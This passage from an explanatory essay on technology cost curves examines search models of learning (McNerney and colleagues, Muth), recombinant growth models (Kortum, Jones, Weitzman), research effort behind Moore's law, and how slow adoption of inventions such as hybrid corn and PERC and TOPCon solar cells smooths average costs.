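According to Muth, the theory also fits three other observations: costs fall more slowly at first than the power law implies, improvements are irregular, and costs eventually stop falling. Costs can stop falling only if the cheapest possible method costs more than zero, because otherwise a cheaper method could always be drawn.

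### Parts that affect one another

Changing one part of a product often affects others. Auerswald, Kauffman and colleagues (1998), in *The Production Recipes Approach to Modeling Technological Innovation*, added such interactions to the search. They call the complete description of an engineering process a recipe, and a change to one step can alter the cost of neighbouring steps. Their simulations of learning on the shop floor matched real experience curves if they chose the right values for the model's six parameters.

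McNerney and his colleagues Doyne Farmer, Sidney Redner and Jessika Trancik simplified the recipe model enough to derive the power law mathematically. Their technology has n components, which can be physical parts or steps in a process. One step might be moving a box across a room, which a forklift does at first and a conveyor belt does later. The connectivity, d, is the number of components whose costs change when engineers alter one of them, including that component itself. Each attempt at improvement has four steps:

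1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the cluster of d components whose costs depend on it.
3. Draw a new cost at random for every component in the cluster.
4. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, keep all of them. Otherwise, keep all the old ones.

The draws need not make all costs equally likely. The chance that a component's new cost falls below some small value c is proportional to c^γ, where γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version. Halving c halves this chance when γ = 1 and divides it by eight when γ = 3.

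Connectivity has the same effect as γ. For the cost of a cluster to fall below a low target, all d of its new costs must be low at the same time. The chance of this is proportional to c^γ multiplied by itself d times, or c^(γd). The average saving from a success is proportional to c. Multiplying the chance of a success by its size gives the average rate at which cost falls with the number of attempts:

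dc/dt = −K·c^(γd+1)

Here K is a constant that depends on n, d and γ. The solution is

c(t) = c(0)·(1 + t/t₀)^(−1/(γd))

The cost barely moves until the number of attempts approaches t₀. After that, it follows Wright's law with α = 1/(γd).

Suppose γ = 1 and each change affects three components (d = 3), so γd = 3. Halving the cost then takes 2³ = 8 times as many attempts. That is three doublings, so each doubling of attempts reduces the cost to 2^(−1/3), or about 79%, of its previous level. This is the "eighty per cent curve" of the aircraft industry. Components that do not affect one another (d = 1) give the same curve if γ = 3.

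| γd | α | Progress ratio | Increase in attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 2 times |
| 2 | 0.50 | 71% | 4 times |
| 3 | 0.33 | 79% | 8 times |
| 4 | 0.25 | 84% | 16 times |
| 6 | 0.17 | 89% | 64 times |

The exponent does not depend on the number of components. A product with more components has a longer slow start, but its cost eventually falls just as fast. McNerney and colleagues checked this in simulations with 10 and 30 components. Costs eventually followed the predicted slope, although with high connectivity they fell even more slowly at first than the formula predicts.

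### Design complexity

In most real products, some components affect many others and some affect few. Engineers record this in a design structure matrix, a square table that marks which components affect which. Take an imaginary machine with four parts:

| Part that engineers change | Other parts affected | Size of its cluster | Smallest cluster that contains the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | None | 1 | 1 |
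| Gearbox | Motor | 2 | 2 |
| Motor | Housing, wiring | 3 | 2 (through the gearbox) |
| Wiring | Housing, gearbox, motor | 4 | 3 (through the motor) |

A part can get cheaper when engineers change it directly, or when they change another part that affects it. Small clusters are the easiest to improve, so in the long run each part improves at a rate set by the smallest cluster that contains it. The last column lists the size of that cluster for each part. The part with the largest number improves most slowly, and its cost eventually dominates the total. McNerney and colleagues call this largest number the design complexity, d*. For the imaginary machine it is 3, because of the wiring, so the cost of the whole machine eventually falls with an exponent of 1/(3γ).

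In general, α = 1/(γd*). If all components have the same connectivity, d* equals d. The formula rests on an informal argument rather than a full proof, but it predicted the long-run slope correctly in every simulated case.

The slowest components are the bottlenecks. To speed up long-run progress, engineers would have to reduce the number of other components tied to a bottleneck. Improving the remaining parts lowers the cost for a while but doesn't change the final slope.

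### Steady progress or a staircase

The number of bottlenecks determines how smooth progress is. McNerney and colleagues simulated three seven-component designs 50,000 times each, with γ = 1.

| Number of bottlenecks | Design complexity d* | Long-run progress ratio | Typical run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 2 | 71% | Stays close to the trend |
| Two | 4 | 84% | Between the other two |
| One | 4 | 84% | Long pauses, then large drops |

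In the design with four bottlenecks, the four slowest components improve at the same average rate, so their costs stay comparable. When one of them is stuck, another is often improving, and the fluctuations stay roughly constant in percentage terms.

In the design with one bottleneck, component 7 has a d value of 4 and the next slowest component has a value of 2, so their costs fall as t^(−1/4) and t^(−1/2). Component 7 therefore becomes ten times as expensive relative to the other each time the number of attempts grows 10,000-fold. Once component 7 makes up most of the total cost, the total hardly changes until someone finds a cheaper version of it, and then the total drops sharply. For a while after such a drop, the next slowest component matters again, and the total falls faster than the long-run slope implies.

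This implies that a technology's cost can fall less smoothly as the technology ages. Many components contribute to the cost at first, but one after another they become too cheap to matter much. In the simulations with one or two bottlenecks, the fluctuations did keep growing for a long time.

A single run can also differ widely from a design's average progress. When one component dominates, most of the difference between runs comes from luck in the draws. Two industries could start with the same design, make the same number of attempts, and still have very different costs decades later.

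### How many bottlenecks would real data require?

McNerney and colleagues did not compare the search model with the yearly noise in Farmer and Lafond's data, but the comparison is possible. Suppose that the bottlenecks lie in clusters that share no components. The chance that attempt k succeeds is then 1/k for each cluster, whatever the values of γ and d. Greater difficulty means that each success lowers log cost by less, but it does not reduce the number of successes.

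If cumulative attempts grow at a log rate of 0.30 a year, each cluster averages 0.30 successes a year, or about one every three years. The sizes of the successes, measured in log cost, have a coefficient of variation of 1. By the formula for random arrivals, about seven equally slow clusters would make yearly noise as large as yearly progress, as it typically is for the 53 technologies. Input prices and profit margins cause some of the noise in real costs, so the true number of clusters should be higher. Still, the model doesn't require hundreds of bottlenecks to produce a curve as smooth as a typical real one.

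The model explains the timing of the noise less well. A lucky draw in the model lowers the cost and so makes the next success less likely, whereas an unlucky stretch leaves plenty of room for improvement. Slightly worse years should therefore tend to follow good ones, and costs should drift back towards the trend. In Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors, however, shocks in neighbouring years tended to have the same sign, so random search of this kind probably did not produce them.

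### Engineers do not search blindly

In the model, each new cost is independent of the current design and of all previous attempts. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better. In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023), Agrawal, McHale and Oettl write that innovators have traditionally used theory or intuition to guide their search and increasingly use AI.

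Factory learning is also often less random than in the model. Von Hippel and Tyre (1995), in *How learning by doing is done*, studied 27 problems that affected two new process machines during their first years in production. They describe how using the machines revealed the problems. An engineer who knows what is going wrong can concentrate on changes that might fix it, instead of drawing from all possible changes.

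Guidance might only increase the share of attempts that succeed. If each guided attempt were as effective as ten random ones, costs would fall sooner but the exponent would stay the same. But guidance could also change the shape of the curve. Suppose engineers start from the current method, and each new cost is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and twice the current cost. Half of all attempts then succeed, however low the cost is, and the expected cost falls by 25% with every attempt, which is an exponential decline in the number of attempts rather than a power law. The power law therefore depends on success getting rarer as cost falls, and randomness alone does not guarantee this.

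Other models of learning can produce differently shaped curves. Jovanovic (1995) discusses a formula popular in economics and psychology, in which productivity rises by a fixed fraction of the gap between its current level and a maximum. Most of the gain comes early, and then productivity levels off. In another model he describes, workers improve because evidence builds up about which action is best. A straight line on logarithmic axes is only one possible result of learning, so a theory has to explain why it is so common.

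### A fixed design and a fixed set of possibilities

The model also assumes that the design structure matrix never changes. This is reasonable for Boeing's wartime production of the B-17, whose basic design was mostly fixed, but much less so for solar modules or chips over several decades. McNerney and colleagues note that improvements often come from changing how components depend on one another. If such a change reduced d* from 4 to 3 while γ stayed at 1, the progress ratio would improve from 84% to 79%, and the cost curve would bend downwards.

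The result also depends on the assumption that the set of possibilities is fixed. Muth argued that data for fixed designs show costs levelling off, as his theory predicts. For whole industries, which keep adopting new designs, the straight line lasts longer. One explanation is that the possibilities improve. In *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976), applied researchers search a given set of possibilities while basic research shifts that set. If both kinds of research continue at a constant level, the long-run rate of progress depends on how fast basic knowledge advances. In other models, the number of possible ideas grows as people combine old ones.

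### Nobody counts the attempts

The model relates cost to the number of attempts, which researchers can hardly ever observe. They usually substitute cumulative production, though McNerney and colleagues also list investment, research spending, installed capacity and time as possible proxies. The choice of proxy affects the measured exponent. If attempts grow only as the square root of cumulative production, a technology with γd = 3 has a measured α of 1/6 instead of 1/3, and a progress ratio of 89% instead of 79%.

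Costs follow Moore's law, falling by a constant percentage each year, only if cumulative attempts grow exponentially, just as Sahal's argument requires exponential growth in cumulative production. With γd = 3 and the same number of attempts every year, cost would fall by about 3% a year after ten years and by only 1% a year after thirty. The search model does not explain why cumulative attempts would grow exponentially.

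Researchers also have no independent way to measure γ. Any progress ratio between 0 and 100% corresponds to some value of γd, so producing an 80% curve is weak evidence for the model. Comparing technologies is a better test. If γ is similar across them, or if the differences average out, technologies with higher design complexity should improve more slowly. When the model appeared in 2011, Trancik told MIT News that it was most useful for comparing technologies with similar components but different complexity, such as different designs for solar cells. She and her colleagues were then starting to compare it with data.

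### What patents reveal about complexity

The most direct test would use design structure matrices, but engineers need long interviews to draw one up for a complex product. The measured complexity also depends on how finely they divide the product, since a matrix of whole systems, such as the fuel system, gives a different value from a matrix of individual parts. In *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, Basnet and Magee (2017) appear to have found only one published matrix for a technology whose rate of improvement they knew.

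They used patents instead. After reading 60 patents in detail, they chose six words or word roots, including "prevent", "overcome" and "failure", that usually signal a conflict between parts or an unwanted side effect. They then counted these words in about 100 of the most-cited patents for each of 27 technologies, whose performance had improved by 3% to 65% a year.

Technologies whose patents used these words less often improved faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and one divided by the word count was 0.56 (p = 0.002), which accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates. Basnet and Magee repeated the calculation for 20 random groups of 14 technologies, and the correlation stayed between 0.41 and 0.81.

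They had a theoretical reason to expect a medium correlation. An earlier model in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) combined the effect of interactions with a second factor, the physical gain from making something larger or smaller. For example, a chip performs better when its parts shrink. The word count cannot capture this second factor.

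The word count is also a rough measure of interactions. In the patents Basnet and Magee read, "failure" described an interaction only 72% of the time. Aircraft had the highest count, but aircraft patents may mention failures often because safety matters so much. Basnet and Magee also dropped "parasitic", which nearly always signalled an interaction, because it never appeared in the patents for 12 of the technologies. It appeared often in integrated circuit patents, so leaving it out made one of the fastest-improving technologies look less complex.

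Engineering gives some support to the idea that chips are less complex in the relevant sense. Daniel Whitney, whose work Basnet and Magee draw on, compared chips with high-power machines. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can isolate the parts electrically, and one part hardly disturbs the next. In high-power machines, the parts must match electrically to transfer energy efficiently, and the power causes side effects such as heat. Limits on weight and size also force designers to use one part for several functions. These differences could explain why chips improve faster than engines, but the patent test did not measure whether technologies with more bottlenecks also have smoother cost curves.

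## How can progress stay exponential when ideas get harder to find?

A search through a fixed set of possibilities slows down. Yet many technologies have kept getting cheaper at a roughly constant percentage rate for decades. Economists face the same puzzle with whole economies. They usually write about productivity, which is output per unit of input. For a single product, productivity is one divided by unit cost, so if it rises at a constant log rate, unit cost falls at the same rate.

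### Heavy tails and more research

In 1997 the economist Sam Kortum modelled ideas as random draws from a fixed distribution of productivities, with producers using only the best idea found so far. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, explains Kortum's result with the same rule that applies to Muth's search: whatever the distribution, the chance of a new record after K draws is about 1/K. If F̄(x) is the share of ideas with productivity above x, then the best productivity, Z, rises with K so that, apart from luck,

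F̄(Z) ≈ 1/K

Kortum gave his distribution a Pareto (power-law) tail, F̄(x) = x^(−β). Putting this into the rule gives Z ≈ K^(1/β). If the cumulative number of draws grows at a log rate g, productivity grows at g/β.

This is the previous section's search model, written in terms of productivity instead of cost. If the chance of drawing a cost below c is proportional to c^γ, the chance of drawing a productivity above x is proportional to x^(−γ). Kortum's result is then Wright's law with draws in place of production. Kortum also gives a reason for the number of draws to grow, which is that researchers make the draws and a growing population can supply more researchers. But for productivity to grow at a constant rate, the number of researchers must rise exponentially.

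In this model, rising effort exactly offsets falling success, so researchers break the record g times a year on average. Each new record raises log productivity by an average of 1/β, however high productivity already is, so log productivity rises by an average of g/β a year. The balance also restores itself after a disturbance. If the number of researchers suddenly doubled and then grew at its old rate, progress would speed up for a while and then return to its old rate.

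### Combining old ideas

Jones has two reservations about Kortum's model. It assumes the Pareto tail, which economists in other fields usually try to derive, and it leaves out the fact that many inventions combine earlier ones. Gutenberg's press, for example, combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. Jones cites Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that the share of American patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50% in the 1800s to over 75% in recent decades.

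Martin Weitzman built a growth model on such combinations in 1998. If a recipe can either include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes. As N grows, this number soon exceeds people's capacity to process the recipes. That capacity then limits growth, and the number of possible recipes hardly affects the growth rate.

Jones gives the combinations a larger role by drawing each recipe's productivity from a thin-tailed distribution, in which exceptional recipes are much rarer than under a power law. The simplest case is the exponential distribution, F̄(x) = e^(−x). Setting this equal to 1/K gives Z ≈ ln K, and the exact average is close to ln K + 0.577.

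If K only grows exponentially, ln K rises by a fixed amount each year, so percentage growth falls toward zero. But if researchers evaluate every recipe that N ingredients allow, ln K is about 0.69·N, and the best productivity is proportional to N. Ten ingredients give 1,023 recipes, excluding the empty one, and an expected best draw of about 7.5. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the best draw as a share of its average.

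| Ingredients | Recipes | Expected best draw | Relative to half as many ingredients | Spread between searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 4.0 | – | 32% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 7.5 | 1.86 times | 17% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 14.4 | 1.92 times | 9% |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 28.3 | 1.96 times | 5% |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 56.0 | 1.98 times | 2% |

Doubling the number of ingredients nearly doubles productivity, although it squares the number of recipes. If the number of ingredients grows by 7% a year, productivity eventually grows by 7% a year too.

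This still requires the right kind of tail:

| Distribution of recipes | If the number of recipes grows exponentially | If the number of ingredients grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | Constant growth rate | Growth explodes |
| Lognormal | Growth rate falls towards zero | Growth rate keeps rising |
| Exponential | Growth rate falls towards zero | Constant growth rate |
| Normal | Growth rate falls towards zero | Constant growth rate, half as high |
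| Gompertz (a very thin tail) | Growth rate falls towards zero | Growth rate falls towards zero |

Jones replaces one assumption about the tail with another that is arguably easier to accept, because it covers the normal, exponential, gamma and several other familiar distributions. His model still needs effort to grow exponentially. In it, the number of ingredients grows at a constant rate because the number of researchers grows with the population.

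Jones finds a distribution for which a constant number of draws a year produces exponential growth. In this distribution, the logarithm of productivity has a Pareto tail with an index of 1. But the shocks to growth are then so large that they have no finite average, and productivity would rise in a few gigantic jumps. He presents this case as an illustration, not a realistic model.

A more serious doubt is whether anyone could evaluate all these recipes, since forty ingredients already allow a trillion. Jones replies that only the good ones take time. He cites a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof, that most combinations are "like chicken ice cream", and notes that chess grandmasters quickly find good moves among an enormous number of continuations. This is plausible, but it requires researchers to recognise most bad recipes without testing them, and the model does not explain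 how they do so. If Weitzman is right that processing capacity is the limit, and the number of recipes researchers can test grows only exponentially, then a thin tail again leads to a slowdown.

### Large ideas or small ones

The two models differ in how many record-setting ideas steady growth requires. Under Kortum's Pareto distribution, each record raises productivity by the same percentage on average, so a constant number of records each year is enough. Under the exponential distribution, each record adds the same absolute amount on average. That amount is a shrinking percentage of productivity as productivity rises, so the number of records each year must grow exponentially.

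Patent counts once supported Kortum's model. The United States granted about 40,000 patents to American inventors in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. By 2019 the figure was 186,000, or 390,000 including foreign inventors. Jones estimates that in Kortum's model this rise would have made the economy grow eight times as fast, but it did not grow that fast.

Changes in patent law explain some of the increase, but Jones finds that patenting grew in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, before most of the surge. A separate count of breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, but unevenly. It fell sharply during the Second World War, stayed roughly level from 1950 to 1980, and then grew about eightfold by 2002. Jones thinks the evidence favours small ideas but admits that all the available measures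 of innovation are poor.

### A pool of ideas that can run dry

Growth models describe whole economies, but Basnet and Magee used recombination to explain why individual technologies improve exponentially and at such different rates. In their 2016 model, all technologies draw on one pool of operating ideas, such as sending light down a fibre by reflecting it off the inside. At each step, every idea gets on average one chance to combine with another. Each attempt pairs two ideas, so there are half as many attempts as ideas, and a success rate of 25% makes the pool grow by 12.5% per step.

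They then limited each combination to using each basic idea at most once. Ten basic ideas now allow only 1,023 ideas in total, the same number as in Jones's example. The pool grows exponentially at first, then levels off as the combinations run out. Only a new basic idea, which comes from science, can restart growth. Each new basic idea roughly doubles the number of possible combinations. A pool growing 12.5% per step doubles about every six steps, so science would have to supply a new basic idea about that often to prevent stagnation indefinitely.

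In simulations that started with twenty basic ideas, growth stayed smooth. With only five basic ideas and slow science, growth repeatedly stalled and restarted, and the average log growth rate fell from about 0.12 per step to 0.055 or 0.039. Progress can therefore also be smooth when basic ideas arrive very irregularly, as long as the existing ones leave plenty of untried combinations.

The growth rate of the pool, k, then determines how fast each technology improves:

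rate of improvement = k·A/d

Here d is the number of components affected by a change, as in McNerney's model, and A measures how strongly performance depends on size. If engineers shrink the features of a chip by 1%, computations per second in a given volume rise by about 3%, so A is 3. For combustion engines, A is 1 or less. Chips improve about seven times as fast as engines, so if A accounts for a factor of three, fewer interactions between components would have to account for the remaining factor of about 2.3. Basnet and Magee regard this comparison as preliminary because it covers only two technologies.

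The formula also implies that noise should be proportional to the rate of improvement. Basnet and Magee cite Farmer and Lafond's data as possible confirmation. The data support this only partially, because noise in them scales with the improvement rate raised to the power 0.72, and proportionality requires an exponent of 1.

As in the other models, exponential growth depends on growing effort. Every idea in the pool has a chance to combine at each step, so the number of attempts rises with the size of the pool. Basnet and Magee acknowledge that growth would stall without this increase. They cite the roughly exponential growth of patents, research spending and engineering graduates as evidence for the assumption.

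### The effort behind Moore's law

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures how much research effort it took to keep Moore's law going. It adds up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divides the total by the average income of American men with a university degree to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. Less talented researchers presumably earn less, so they count for less in this measure.

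By this measure, research effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, so it fell by a factor of 18 over the period. This is a fall of 6.8% a year, or a halving about every ten years. They kept the figure of 18 in the 2020 journal version.

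The measured increase in research effort depends on which spending is counted. If each firm's spending counts only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, effort grew eightfold. A broader measure gives a factor of 26. Counting only Intel's spending gives a factor of 347, but Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so this mostly reflects the growth of one firm. According to the blog Nintil, a later study by Böing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States and reached a similar conclusion.

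Critics have objected mainly to Bloom and colleagues' definition of an idea, which treats a constant percentage increase as a constant flow of ideas. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that another doubling of chip density unsurprisingly takes far more researchers than the first, because 25 doublings have already made chips about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues calculate in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that if each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold.

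This is the same disagreement as whether to define ideas as large, as Kortum does, or small, as Jones does. The choice of unit matters less for the puzzle of smooth cost curves, because the percentage decline stays constant and sustaining it took more and more research under either definition.

Guzey and colleagues also question the number 18. Starting from the lower estimate of eight, they halve it because semiconductors found new uses unrelated to transistor density, such as solar cells. They then divide by four in case the best engineers moved to software, and halve it again in case older firms had become more bureaucratic, which would mean that effort fell by half. But these three corrections are guesses, and Guzey and colleagues consider it very unlikely that effort stayed constant. In a reply published with the essay, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone believes that as many researchers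 of equal quality worked on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. It seems safe to conclude that effort rose, though by how much is uncertain.

A more important limitation for explaining smoothness is that Bloom and colleagues assumed transistor counts grew at a constant rate over the whole period. Their calculation shows that effort rose over four decades, but it can't show whether years of unusually high effort brought unusually fast progress.

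### One search still moves in steps

All these models explain the average rate of progress, but a single search still progresses in jumps, as in Muth's model. Jones removes the jumps by averaging over infinitely many products, each with its own search.

The Moore's law figures give a rough idea of how much averaging this might take. Suppose chip research were a single search of Kortum's kind, with each researcher making the same number of draws every year. Effort grew at a log rate of about 0.067 a year, so in the long run researchers would break the record once every 15 years. To match the actual growth in transistor counts, each record would have to multiply the count by about 170. If progress depended equally on 30 independent searches, yearly noise would be about as large as yearly progress. With 120 searches, the noise would be half as large. Fewer searches would be enough if better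 tools let each researcher try more ideas every year.

With thin tails, progress from a single search also gets smoother over time. In Jones's exponential case, if the number of ingredients grows by 7% a year, a search with 10 ingredients breaks its record about once every two years, and each record improves on the last by about 13%. With 100 ingredients, it breaks its record about five times a year, each time by only 1.4%. In Kortum's model, the jumps stay equally large and equally frequent. In McNerney's model, progress can become more jumpy as a technology ages, because a single bottleneck comes to dominate its cost. Long cost series could therefore help researchers choose between the models, if they could separate these jumps from changes in input prices and profit margins.

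Averaging over many searches also fails to smooth progress if they all stall together. In Basnet and Magee's model, every technology depends on the same pool of ideas, so when the pool runs out of combinations, all the technologies stop improving until science supplies a new basic idea.

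## How long does one invention take to reach the average cost?

In the search models, cost drops as soon as someone finds a better method, but real producers take years to switch. If a new process halves cost but produces only a tenth of an industry's output, the industry's average cost falls by 5%. Cost curves might therefore be smooth because inventions spread slowly, even if important inventions are rare.

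Economists distinguish between best-practice cost, the cost of the newest method in use, and average-practice cost, the average over all methods in use. An invention lowers best-practice cost when the first producer uses it, and lowers average-practice cost as other producers adopt it.

### Why old factories stay open

The economist W. E. G. Salter explained in a 1960 book why modern and outdated factories can operate side by side. He described his theory as "a model of the delay in the utilisation of new techniques of production" (quoted in Thirtle and Ruttan, 1986, *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion*).

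The delay arises because the decision to build a factory depends on different costs from the decision to keep one open. It pays to build a new factory if the expected price covers its capital cost and its variable costs (labour, energy and materials). The owner of an old factory has already spent the capital, so it pays to keep producing until the price falls below the variable costs.

Suppose a new factory has variable costs of $60 and capital costs of $20 per unit. At a price of $80, an old factory with variable costs of $75 stays open, although the new one uses less labour, energy and material. If later factories can produce for $70 in total and competition brings the price down to $70, the old factory closes.

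A simple formula shows how long factories last under this rule. Let the price always equal the total cost of a new factory, which falls at a log rate m, and let capital make up a share k of that cost. A factory's own variable cost stays fixed, so it closes after T years, when e^(−mT) = 1 − k. This gives

T = −ln(1 − k)/m

At m = 0.04, a factory lasts about 7 years if capital is a quarter of total cost and 17 years if it is half. At m = 0.10, a factory with capital at half of total cost lasts only 7 years. Old methods therefore survive longest where capital is a large share of total cost and progress is slow.

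The model assumes that owners cannot modernise a factory after building it. Førsund and Hjalmarsson (2008) describe a strict version of this assumption by Leif Johansen in *Dynamic Analysis of Structural Change and Productivity Measurement*, in which the amounts of labour, energy and material per unit of output are fixed from the start. Johansen thought the best way to test this was to look at the equipment and talk to engineers.

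Prices can respond to an invention sooner than average costs do. In Førsund and Hjalmarsson's account, new factories add to supply, which lowers the price and drives out the factories with the highest variable costs. The price can fall to a new factory's total cost per unit while many older factories are still running. Adoption lags should therefore smooth average-cost data more than selling-price data, such as the data for solar modules.

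Some delays are also longer than Salter's rule would justify. Thirtle and Ruttan report a study of steelmaking by Sumrall, who compared the returns on furnaces of different ages. He rejected the hypothesis that firms had adopted the basic oxygen furnace at the best rate, and found that large firms were slower to adopt it than smaller ones.

### S-shaped adoption

Corn farmers plant new seed every year, so they have no old factory to protect, but they still took years to switch to hybrid corn. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the share of acreage that farmers in different parts of the United States planted with hybrid seed. These curves are S-shaped, with adoption slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again at the end.

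One way to derive the curve is to treat adoption like an infection. Each period, the number of new adopters depends on how many people already use the method and how many do not. If f is the share of output made with it,

df/dt = β·f·(1 − f)

and therefore

f(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the date at which adoption reaches half, and β is its speed. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/β years. (If some producers never switch, f is the share of the eventual maximum.)

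Griliches (1960) explains in a later summary, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, that at a speed of 1.00, hybrids went from 12% to 88% of acreage in four years, and at a speed of 0.5, they took eight. Adoption was fastest in and around Iowa, where farmers had more to gain because hybrids raised yields by about 15 to 20% everywhere and Iowa's yields were already high. Even so, almost no farmer planted only hybrid corn on the first try.

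The starting dates differed even more than the speeds. Parts of Iowa reached 10% in 1936, but parts of Alabama did so only after 1948. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and seed companies began where they expected the largest profits. Average practice therefore changed more gradually across the country than it did in a typical district. If the cost of farming an acre had stayed the same, the higher yields would have taken well over a decade to cut the cost of a bushel by 13 to 17%.

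Industrial firms adopted innovations no faster. Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, studied how twelve important innovations spread among firms in four industries. It typically took five to ten years, and often longer, for half the firms in an industry to begin using one. More profitable innovations spread faster, and those that needed a larger investment spread more slowly. The logistic curve fitted the data well, although Thirtle and Ruttan point out that Mansfield had only about ten observations per innovation and that the sample left out smaller firms.

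Counting the firms that have adopted an invention also understates the delay. A railway that buys one diesel locomotive counts as an adopter, but steam engines may still pull most of its trains. Average cost depends on the share of output made with the new method, which rises only as firms extend that method to the rest of their operations. Mansfield studied how thirty American railways replaced steam with diesel and found S-shaped curves for this stage too.

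### One invention that halves cost

In this example, an industry's existing process costs $100 per unit, a new process costs $50 per unit, and nothing else changes. The new process spreads along a logistic curve from 10% of output in year 0 to 90% in year 10, so the curve's growth rate, β, is 0.44 per year.

| Year | Share of output from the new process | Average cost | Fall during the previous year |
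|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $95 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 21% | $89 | 3.5% |
| 4 | 39% | $80 | 5.8% |
| 6 | 61% | $70 | 7.2% |
| 8 | 79% | $61 | 6.4% |
| 10 | 90% | $55 | 4.1% |

Over these ten years, log cost falls by an average of 0.055 a year, or slightly more than 5%. The decline is fastest, at just over 7% a year, when the new process makes up about 59% of output. This is past the 50% mark because each dollar saved is a larger percentage of average cost once that cost has fallen.

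Now suppose three such inventions each halve the remaining cost, and they reach half of output in years 5, 10 and 22. If every factory adopted each one immediately, cost would halve in those three years and stay flat in other years. With ten-year adoption, the yearly decline rises to about 11% around year 9, slows to 4% around year 17 and rises again to more than 7% around year 23. Cost never stops falling, because the third invention begins to spread before the second has finished spreading.

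On a log scale, the largest departure from a straight line between years 0 and 27 is about 0.19, compared with 0.62 if adoption were immediate. A reader could easily mistake the curve for a steady trend with some noise, although three inventions caused the entire fall in cost.

### What happens over longer periods

The earlier random-arrival model shows how much of this smoothing lasts. Suppose that inventions of equal size arrive at random, once a decade on average, and that each lowers log cost along the same ten-year logistic curve. The table gives the typical fluctuation in total progress as a percentage of its average.

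| Period | Everyone adopts at once | Adoption takes ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 316% | 85% |
| 10 years | 100% | 75% |
| 30 years | 58% | 53% |

Slow adoption greatly smooths the fall in cost from one year to the next but hardly affects total progress over thirty years, because it spreads out the effect of each invention without changing how many inventions there are. An industry that happens to get one invention in thirty years, when it would normally get three, will still make only about a third of its usual progress.

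*Long waves and 'evolutionary chaos' in a simple Schumpeterian model*, by Silverberg and Lehnert (1993), finds something similar for a whole economy. In this model, inventions arrive at random at a constant average rate. Firms can use them only by buying new equipment, and they invest most in the equipment that earns the highest profits. Newer equipment gradually replaces older equipment, while wages and employment respond.

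Silverberg (2003) explains in *Long Waves* that the rate of invention in the model has almost no correlation with productivity growth in the same year, but predicts it well 20 to 30 years later. The economy also goes through fast and slow periods in irregular cycles of roughly 40 to 60 years. Reiner Franke later used simulations to link the length of these cycles to how long the equipment lasts.

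By contrast, when every firm adopts an invention immediately, as in a growth model by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, productivity rises in jumps. Silverberg says that nobody would seriously look for such a pattern in real data, but he also finds the evidence for long waves in real economies unconvincing. The model with slow replacement shows that random inventions can produce gradual change, but not that slow replacement causes the smooth cost curves of individual products.

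### From PERC to TOPCon

Solar cells have recently gone through two quick replacements. The first was the switch to PERC cells, which have an extra layer on the back that reduces the loss of electric charge and reflects unused light into the silicon. Researchers at the University of New South Wales developed them in the 1980s, about three decades before they became standard. The China Photovoltaic Industry Association estimates that PERC's market share was about a third in 2018, two thirds in 2019 and nine tenths in 2021.

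TOPCon cells, which place a very thin oxide layer between the silicon and the electrical contact, then replaced PERC cells even faster. TOPCon's share rose from about 8% in 2022 to 23% in 2023 and 71% in 2024, while PERC's fell from 88% to about 21%. If adoption follows a logistic curve, these figures imply that going from 10% to 90% takes three to five years for PERC and less than three for TOPCon.

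Rapid growth partly explains the speed. If an industry doubles its capacity in two years and uses the new design in every new factory, the design makes up half of capacity by then, even if nobody scraps an old machine. Manufacturers could also convert many existing production lines, which Salter's model rules out.

A large jump would still be visible in the cost curve with adoption this fast. If a new cell halved the cost of a module and spread in three years, log cost would fall by about 0.18 a year, nearly twice solar's usual rate. But a change of cell design affects only some of the costs. If it lowered the cost of a module by 5%, log cost would fall by less than 0.02 a year, far below the typical yearly noise of 0.15. Such an invention is hard to see mainly because its effect is small, and its gradual spread makes it only slightly harder.

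### Comparing best and average practice

If slow adoption were the main reason for smooth curves, the best available technology should improve in jumps while the average in use improves smoothly. Solar cells partly fit this pattern. A silicon cell from the University of New South Wales, with an efficiency of about 25%, held the laboratory record from the late 1990s until 2014. The average efficiency of commercial modules still rose from 13% in 2001 to 15.2% in 2012. It could keep rising without a new laboratory record because it was so far below the existing one.

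This comparison covers efficiency rather than cost, and efficiency was only one of several reasons module costs fell. A laboratory record is also a rough measure of best practice, because factories may not have been able to make such a cell at a competitive price.

Chips are much harder to explain this way. Moore counted the components on the most complex chips available, so his series leaves out older chips still in production. It still followed a fairly steady exponential trend for decades. Adoption lags can't have smoothed it, except where chipmakers were slow to adopt their suppliers' new tools and materials. The costs of transistors and memory chips are also weakly correlated between neighbouring years, which counts against long lags.

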